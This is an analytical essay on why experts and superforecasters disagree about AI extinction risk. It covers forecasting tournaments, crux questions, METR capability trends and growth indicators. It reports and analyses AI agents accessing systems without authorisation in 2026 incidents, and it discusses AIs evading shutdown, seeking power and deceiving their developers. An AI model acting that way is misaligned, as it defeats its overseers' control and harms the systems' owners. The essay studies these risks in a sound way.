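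The disagreement about danger has at least two parts. Most of the concerned participants thought that a sufficiently capable AI would probably acquire goals that conflict with human survival, while the sceptics thought that only a small portion of the goals it might have would do so. The sceptics also thought it would be very hard to kill everyone. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, their median rose to 1%, compared with 32% for the concerned group. Because that is a 32-fold gap, the difficulty of killing the last survivors explains some of the disagreement but not most of it.

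### The 2022 tournament

The sceptics came from an earlier project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the same institute ran from June to October 2022. The tournament is a useful second check because its participants were not chosen for extreme views on AI. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%.

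The extinction forecasts differ by a factor of about 8, far less than 167, so a large part of the later gap reflects how the organisers picked the two groups. Dividing each group's extinction forecast by its catastrophe forecast gives 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. The groups therefore roughly agreed on how likely a catastrophe is to end in extinction, and nearly all of their disagreement was about whether a catastrophe would happen. If a catastrophe is itself the break, the claim implies this pattern, but we would also see it if both groups expected powerful AI and only one thought it dangerous.

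The experts also disagreed widely among themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, report that the middle half of the experts' estimates of extinction risk ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The top of that range is 48 times the bottom, while the two groups' medians differ by a factor of about 8. The superforecasters' upper quartile was 1%, well inside the experts' range. An explanation that assigns one prior to each group leaves out most of this variation.

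### The same history and different base rates

The two sides agree on the historical facts, and nobody in the collaboration disputed that humanity has survived every technology so far. But according to Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans reached new continents and many large mammals disappeared.

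A pessimist who reasons this way does not need to assume a break. If the pattern is that more capable species displace less capable ones, AI would continue it, and human survival alongside smarter machines would be the exception. The continuity hypothesis then predicts catastrophe, much as it can predict an economic explosion for someone who thinks growth has always accelerated. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary.

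One concerned participant described the difference as "default-success" against "default-failure". The sceptics tend to list the things that would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and the concerned group lists the things that would all have to go right for it to survive. Suppose each list has four items, each with an even chance. The chance of extinction is then 6% by the sceptics' method and 94% by the concerned group's. Choosing a default therefore has a similar effect to choosing a break probability, though the people who make these lists may never state one.

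### What new evidence would mean

The collaboration also tested the premise about evidence. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 might change people's forecasts, and selected the most promising. For each selected question, participants gave the chance of a "yes" and their forecast of existential catastrophe if the answer was "yes". Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated the forecast implied by a "no".

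The question expected to bring the groups closest together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find an AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a sceptic they call Blake, who forecast 0.2%, and a concerned participant they call Yael, who forecast 22.9%. A "yes" would move Blake to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, while a "no" would leave Blake at about 0.2% and lower Yael to 19.4%. If the probability of a "yes" is 22%, the pair's combined estimate, the expected gap falls from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.7. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and put the reduction at about 5%.

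If even the best question closes so little of the gap, the premise that evidence does not separate the hypotheses looks about right for the years to 2030. But the groups disagreed about what the evidence would mean. The sceptics' median forecast would be 1% after a "yes" and 0.1% after a "no", a tenfold difference in the odds. The concerned group's medians would be 25% and 23%, and the odds would differ by a factor of only 1.1.

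Participants also disagreed about whether growth above 15% would raise or lower the risk. Ten of the 22 thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign that AI was becoming dangerously powerful, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it. Both groups were split this way, so a single prior that separates optimists from pessimists cannot explain the disagreement.

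A theorem by the economist Robert Aumann gives some support to the view that the disagreement involves priors of some kind. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that rational Bayesians with identical priors must have identical posteriors if each one's posterior and rationality are common knowledge. The participants knew each other's forecasts and still disagreed, so they started from different priors, fell short of ideal rationality, or did not fully trust each other's rationality. The theorem does not show which prior must differ. It could be the prior on what follows a break or on what a piece of evidence means, and the forecasts suggest differences in both at least as strongly as a difference in the prior on a break.

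### Are arguments part of the prior?

Many pessimists would object that their break probability isn't a prior, because they reached it through arguments about how AI works. One of these is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown.

The objection is fair, because people can learn from a good argument even when it brings no new data. But the argument then has to be weighed like any other evidence, with a Bayes factor that depends on how often false alarms produce equally persuasive arguments. Suppose two people start with a 5% probability, and both think that if the danger were real, someone would certainly have made a persuasive case for it. One thinks that false alarms produce an equally persuasive case half the time, so the Bayes factor is 2 and the probability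 rises to about 10%. The other thinks this happens one time in 20, so the factor is 20 and the probability rises to 51%.

This seems close to what happened in the collaboration. The sceptics knew the arguments but doubted that reasoning with many theoretical steps was a good way to predict the future, while the concerned group gave such reasoning more weight. Two people with the same prior probability of a break could disagree widely for this reason alone.

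In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, one commenter suggested that the difference follows from the positions themselves. A sceptic can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, whereas a pessimist has to explain why the future will differ from the past, and that takes theory. Another commenter accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. Only a record of how such arguments have fared could show how far to trust them, and the collaboration did not assemble one.

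### Does the probability depend on how one describes the world?

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* takes the case for priors much further. The essay calls a probability canonical if reasonable scientific frameworks all give about the same value for it, given the evidence. The chance of a large asteroid striking the earth is canonical because, once orbits have been observed, every framework gives a similar figure. The essay argues that the chance of an AI catastrophe is not canonical, because an uneventful year is equally consistent with a framework that predicts a later catastrophe and one that predicts safety.

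The essay compares a framework to a programming language. One way to set priors is to halve a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in its shortest description. A future in which AI deceives its makers may have a short description in one language and a long one in another, so two ideal reasoners could assign it very different priors. The invariance theorem limits the difference in description length to the length of a program that translates between the languages.

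That limit is too loose to help much. The odds that correspond to break probabilities of 0.3% and 50% differ by a factor of about 330, or 8.4 bits, while a translator between two views of the world could easily be thousands of bits long. The theorem therefore allows gaps far larger than the one between the sceptics and the concerned group, and it gives no reason to prefer either language.

The essay is right that an uneventful record is weak evidence, but it exaggerates when it says that a thousand years of safe AI would not outweigh anyone's prior. The concerned group gave a 35% chance to a bad outcome before 2100, and the sceptics gave 7.6%. Reaching 2100 without one would favour the sceptics' view by about 1.4 to 1, which is weak evidence but not worthless. A framework that implies a 1% risk every year would give a thousand safe years a probability of only 0.004%. Such a record would count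 against any framework that predicts catastrophe, unless the framework keeps postponing the date.

The essay also describes how people with different frameworks can interpret the same event in opposite ways. If an AI system discovers many unknown security flaws, one person sees capabilities advancing faster than control, while another sees a warning that will prompt governments to act. The participants' split over rapid growth is a real example of this, and it supports the essay's position better than the thousand safe years do.

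### Temperament

The two groups may also differ in personality. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that the sceptics spent longer on each question and met more of their deadlines, which might mean they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers of the project's report guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experience. The institute presents these as ideas for further research. The participants didn't take a personality test, and the two groups were recruited through different channels, which could also explain their working habits.

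Even a proven link between temperament and views on AI catastrophe would be compatible with the explanation from priors. Temperament might be why one person starts with a higher break probability or gives more credit to a theoretical argument, but that would not show whose starting point was better.

### Can such probabilities guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of the claim about priors but draw a harsher conclusion. They suspect that forecasts of AI catastrophe largely reflect the priors people had when they joined the debate, because there is little evidence that could change them. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a doubter by counting similar past cases, deriving it from a reliable theory or pointing to a good forecasting record. They think all three fail here because there are no past cases similar to extinction from AI, no theory describes how people might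 lose control of AI, and a good record on elections or wars may not carry over.

They add that ordinary scoring could not reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always knows the true probability of an event, and another also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. Telling them apart with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under a logarithmic scoring rule. If they are right, a superforecaster's good general record cannot show whether their forecast of 0.38% should be one in a million.

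This is a strong reason not to treat any single figure as a measurement, but a weaker reason to ignore the question, since Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. A government that does nothing because it has no reliable probability is still treating the risk as too small to justify a response.

How much the probability matters depends on the policy. One sceptic in the collaboration thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. An optimist and a pessimist with very different break probabilities could therefore support the same precaution if it imposed little burden. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would heavily burden some people and companies. Whether the ban is worthwhile could well depend on whether the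 risk is 0.1% or 20%, so the objection is strong in that case.

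## What evidence would move each side's break probability?

An event is evidence for a break if it is more likely when a break is coming than when it isn't. Optimists and pessimists can use the same event as a test if each side states both probabilities in advance. Otherwise either side can claim afterwards that it expected the event.

Suppose both sides agree that some event has a 10% chance of happening by 2030 under continuity and a 30% chance if a break is coming. If it happens, everyone's odds of a break triple. An optimist's probability rises from 0.3% to 0.9%, and a pessimist's from 50% to 75%. If it doesn't happen, the Bayes factor is 70/90, or 0.78, which lowers the optimist's probability to 0.23% and the pessimist's to 44%.

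The two log-odds always shift by the same amount, so a single event of this strength cannot make the two sides agree. The optimist's probability would rise above 50% only after six independent events of this strength, and the pessimist's would fall to 0.3% only after about 23 absences.

Other events would be evidence for continuity. If both sides gave an event a 60% chance under continuity and a 20% chance if a break is coming, seeing it happen would lower the pessimist's probability of a break from 50% to 25%. If a pessimist cannot name any such event, good news could hardly change their forecast.

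The pessimist in the first example should give the event a 20% chance, halfway between 10% and 30%. Their break probability then has a 20% chance of rising to 75% and an 80% chance of falling to 44%, which averages to 50%, where it started. Any consistent forecaster's current probability equals the average they expect it to have later, so someone who expects to be more worried next year should already be more worried now.

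### Asking experts for indicators

Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute searched systematically for good indicators. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the project. A conditional tree is a diagram of possible events that shows how a forecast changes if each one happens. The forecast here was the chance that AI causes human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100.

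The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave their probability of extinction, then suggested events that would change it a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening by a given year. Most interviewees suggested signs of rising risk. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions, most with precise conditions for a "yes". For example, the answer to the question about AI taking control of people's affairs is "yes" if AI systems in some democracy stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election, or if one of several similar conditions is met.

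Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and the researchers used their answers, among other criteria, to choose a shortlist. The same eight then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. They had all taken part in the adversarial collaboration as sceptics, and their average forecast of extinction was 0.25%. Eleven concerned experts, whose average forecast was 16.8%, each answered a random selection of the shortlisted questions.

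McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to change their forecast. They measured each change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same quantity that gave the average evidence per observation earlier:

**value of information = P(yes) × *D*(forecast after yes, forecast now) + P(no) × *D*(forecast after no, forecast now)**

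They then divided the result by the value of learning for certain whether extinction will happen, which is the largest possible value. If the question were instead whether a break is coming, the event with probabilities of 10% and 30% would score 4.7% for the pessimist and 2.2% for the optimist. An event that would greatly change someone's probability but almost certainly won't happen can still score close to zero.

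Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as popular questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold (*p* = 0.025). Among questions due later, they scored eleven times as high, but there were so few questions that the difference could more easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.10).

The ninefold figure probably overstates the interviews' advantage. The superforecasters helped select the interview questions they later scored, whereas the researchers chose the platform questions mainly for their popularity. A single answer also raised the figure from roughly sixfold to ninefold. One superforecaster gave AI control of people's affairs only a 0.5% chance, but said it would raise their forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. That answer scored 25%, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%.

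### The highest-scoring questions

The table shows eight of the questions, with each group's average score as a percentage of the maximum.

| Event | Due by | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response fails | 2050 | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of voting, banking, travel or similar | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
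| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers try to disable an AI system that has sought power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts judge that small groups could make extinction-level pathogens | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| An AI system from a leading laboratory is found to have been deceptive | 2030 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| AI investment is high while safety work and political attention lag | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
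| No AI system is both generally capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The experts learned most from questions about alignment, which is whether a system reliably does what its makers intend. The superforecasters put more weight on visible harm. With so few participants, none of the differences between questions within either group was statistically significant.

The two groups would sometimes draw opposite conclusions from the same event. If no capable, aligned system exists by 2070, the experts' forecasts would rise by half on average, while the superforecasters' would fall by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters would take this as a sign that nobody had built general AI. The question combines two events, slow progress and failed alignment, so it is a poor test unless both sides agree on which one happened.

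The experts gave a 54% chance that developers would try to disable a power-seeking system by 2050. If that happened, their average forecast of extinction would rise from 17% to about 24%, and if it didn't, the forecast would fall by a similar amount, to about 10%. But they couldn't rule it out until 2050, and their questions due by 2030 scored only 0.6% on average, compared with 5.9% for the later ones.

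Seven of the superforecasters also considered combinations of four of their highest-ranked questions: the million deaths, the restrictions on people's lives, the pathogens and the power-seeking system. If all four happened, their average forecast would rise from 0.94% to 10%. (Two of the seven had raised their forecasts since the main survey.) Even 10% would be lower than the concerned experts' initial forecast.

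### Which questions have been settled?

The shortlisted questions have deadlines from 2030 to 2070, but some could be settled sooner. The election question would be answered "yes" as soon as AI systems shut people out of an election. The revenue question could be answered "no" as soon as revenue fails to double over any two-year period, but it can't be answered "yes" before 2030. One question that missed the shortlist is due at the end of 2026. It asks, among other things, whether AI systems have written academic review articles and commercial apps entirely by themselves.

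In May 2026, four of the leading questions were still open in Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, a market where people bet on the chance of extinction given each answer. The market had little trading, and its prices were inconsistent. The overall chance of extinction must lie between the chance after a "yes" and the chance after a "no". The prices for the question about a revenue target imply an overall chance between 5% and 13%, while those for the question about a developer shutting down a power-seeking system imply one between 13% and 45%. Both ranges can be right only if the overall chance is exactly 13%, the revenue target is certain to be met and no developer ever shuts down a power-seeking system.

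Small groups on Metaculus have forecast two of the events directly. In October 2024, 12 people answering *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* gave a 70% chance of a shutdown over power-seeking. In January 2025, 16 people answering *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* gave a 7.9% chance of AI systems shutting people out of ordinary life.

### Trends in capability

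Much of the argument about whether AI progress has already sped up concerns a measure from METR called the 50% time horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled human needs. Most of the tasks involve software or research. The paper found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have accelerated in 2024.

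METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) repeated the measurement with more tasks. The doubling time depends heavily on which models the fit includes. The last column shows how long the horizon would take to grow from 320 minutes, the figure for the best model in the data (Claude Opus 4.5), to 160 hours, about a month of work.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to reach 160 hours |
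|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 197 days | 3.6-fold | 2.6 years |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 1.8 years |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 1.2 years |

Each row assumes either that a break occurred or that none did. A single line fitted to all the AI models since 2019 assumes one regime, while a line that starts in 2024 assumes a new regime began then and ignores the earlier data. An optimist who quotes 197 days and a pessimist who quotes 89 are both using METR's data, but neither figure is evidence for the assumption behind it. Testing for a break would require comparing statistical models with and without one, as in the coal-mine example.

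In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox sees two trends, the faster one beginning during 2024, and gives the arrival of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 as one explanation. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* also treats the acceleration as real but expects a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the recent gains partly to a rapid increase in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which cannot keep growing so fast once it uses a sizeable share of available computing power. On that view, there may be two breaks, with the second reversing much of the first.

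In March 2025, METR raised the possibility of a break in 2024 and mentioned a doubling time of three to five months. Models released after that provide a fairer test, because picking 2024 after looking at the chart would exaggerate the evidence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes in the revised data. Nine months later, the horizon would have been about 146 minutes with a doubling time of seven months, or about 285 minutes with one of four months. Opus 4.5, released that November, reached 320 minutes.

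METR's uncertainty ranges are wide, at 32 to 106 minutes for the first model and 170 to 729 minutes for the second. If these are 95% intervals with independent errors, the result is nearly four times as probable on the faster trend as on the slower one. That would raise a 10% probability of an acceleration to about 29%. This estimate is rough because it uses only two models and ignores how far individual models usually deviate from the trend.

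The choice of tasks also affects the result. METR's new tasks lowered the measured horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend line since 2023 steeper. Only 5 of the 31 tasks thought to take at least eight hours have been timed with people, and the other times are estimates. METR also says few of its tasks are still beyond the latest models, so the measurements are least certain at the longest horizons, where a break would be most visible.

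Akimov's personal blog, *AGI Progress Journal*, reports that METR's February 2026 update put the doubling time at 183 days for all years and 123 days since 2023. METR made a further correction in March. Akimov's own estimates were 100 days since 2024 and 46 days for the latest six months. The doubling time gets shorter with each later start date, but this would also happen if progress were accelerating smoothly, without a break. A single unusual model can also distort the six-month estimate more than the others.

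A forecast by the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel should help to separate these trends. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports the panel's estimates of the longest task that, by the end of the year, a model would complete 80% of the time. The figure at the time of the survey was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

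If the panel answered around the beginning of May and the 80% horizon grows at the same rate as the 50% horizon, a doubling time of 197 days gives an 80% horizon of about 3.5 hours. A doubling time of 131 days gives 5.5 hours, and one of 89 days gives about 10. The experts and superforecasters therefore forecast almost exactly what the trend since 2019 implies without a break. A result close to 10 hours would be strong evidence against their forecast.

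Their longer forecasts were even more cautious. The 197-day trend would reach eight hours in the summer of 2027, but the median superforecaster expected this in 2028, the median expert in 2030, and the median member of the public in 2037.

Even a definite acceleration in AI progress might not change both sides' estimates of catastrophic risk. McCaslin and colleagues asked experts and superforecasters how AI matching human intelligence before 2040 would affect the risk of extinction. The experts' forecasts would rise by about 40% on average, while the superforecasters' would hardly change. The sceptics already expected powerful AI this century, so faster progress mainly changes when they expect it to arrive.

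### Economic growth

Annual growth figures are a slow way to detect a modest break. World output doubled in the 19 years to 2019, an average of about 3.7% a year. If individual years vary around that average with a standard deviation of two percentage points, a lasting rise to 4.7% would be a shift of half a standard deviation. Someone who started with a 10% probability of such a break would need about 41 years of data to reach 95%. If growth jumped to 15%, a single year would be enough even for someone who started at 0.1%, but explosive growth would already be under way.

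The two groups in the adversarial collaboration put the chance of growth above 15% by 2070 at 2% and 43%. Someone who started with equal confidence in the two forecasts would become 96% confident in the higher one if such growth occurred, but only 63% confident in the lower one if 2070 came without it. Each year without such growth is therefore slight evidence for the lower forecast, and such evidence will not settle the matter for decades.

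Some indicators should change before total growth does, so they can give forecasters an earlier warning. If AI is about to replace workers on a large scale, output per hour should rise faster, investment in machines and software should increase, and a larger share of income should go to their owners. Each of these can also change for other reasons. For example, output per hour often jumps when a recession ends, so a good year for productivity is fairly probable under continuity and has a low Bayes factor for a break.

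Revenue from AI would show a change sooner. If it doubled every two years from 2023 to 2030, it would grow about elevenfold. The superforecasters gave this a 33% chance and said it would multiply their forecast of extinction by about 2.5 on average. The experts gave it a 17% chance, and their forecasts would rise by about a fifth. Pessimists can read rapid growth as a sign that AI is taking over more work, but optimists can answer that a useful product or an investment boom would also produce it. An eventual slowdown would be weak evidence for either side, because no industry can grow faster than the whole economy forever.

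### Incidents involving AI agents

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) accessed real computer systems without authorisation. Pessimists see an agent that ignores its limits to complete a task as an early form of the behaviour they fear, and think a more capable agent would be harder to stop. Optimists can point out that software has always done unintended things, and that people discovered these incidents and can learn from them.

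Each side's earlier forecasts are a better guide than its current explanations of the incidents. In 2023 the superforecasters gave a 32% chance that by 2030 an investigation, a panel of experts or a leading laboratory would report deception by an advanced AI system, and the experts gave 66%. A "yes" would raise the superforecasters' forecasts of extinction about threefold on average, but the experts' by only a tenth, because most experts already expected it. If the 2026 incidents are similar evidence, they should move optimists more than pessimists in relative terms. The threefold average probably overstates how far a typical optimist would move, because across all the interview questions due by 2030, the middle half of the superforecasters' answers ranged from no change to a rise of 50%.

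Unauthorised access alone would not settle the question about power-seeking. The behaviours listed in the question include hacking and getting round a developer's attempts to limit what a system does. But the developer must also try to disable or destroy the system, and the system must have cost at least $5 million to develop. Stopping one run or taking away an agent's access might not count. The question about deception is easier to settle, since a public report of deceptive behaviour by a leading laboratory is enough even if nobody was harmed.

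Incident counts need the same care as the thousand years without asphalt. Suppose incidents rise from two in one year to four in the next, while the use of agents grows tenfold. A constant rate per hour of use would have produced about 20 incidents, so the agents have become safer per hour. Someone worried about total harm will look at the number of incidents, while someone who wants to know whether developers are gaining control will look at the hourly rate. Both measures depend on companies reporting what happened, so a new reporting rule could look like a break.

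### Have forecasters changed their minds?

Some forecasters have changed their estimates, mostly of when advanced AI will arrive. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* follows individual forecasters, so changes in who responds cannot affect the result. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, researchers at the AI Futures Project, moved their dates for AGI later during 2025. In 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier. Reversals like this are compatible with good reasoning, because a forecaster whose revisions always went in the same direction should have expected the next one.

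By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that AI Futures had moved its dates slightly earlier and that its researchers were somewhat more confident in them. The group's original model used METR's time horizons to predict when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, so its forecasts and METR's measurements are partly the same evidence. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher says that software forecasts made a month earlier already looked much too conservative.

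The Institute's panel has changed its mind less visibly. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Many experts are therefore too unsure to belong clearly to either side.

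In the June 2026 survey, experts and superforecasters both gave AGI a median probability of about 80% by 2100. If it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The superforecasters also forecast faster progress than the experts on METR's eight-hour tasks, so they are not just the group that expects slow progress. In 2023, optimists and pessimists already agreed about AGI's arrival, so the agreement in 2026 doesn't show that their views have moved closer.

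There is less evidence that people change their forecasts of catastrophe itself. Between July 2023 and spring 2024, two of the seven superforecasters who considered combinations of events raised their forecasts of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The other five did not change theirs. McCaslin and colleagues say the two increases may have come from events in between or from thinking through the combinations. They propose asking the participants again once the 2030 questions are settled, to see whether people change their forecasts as much as they said they would.
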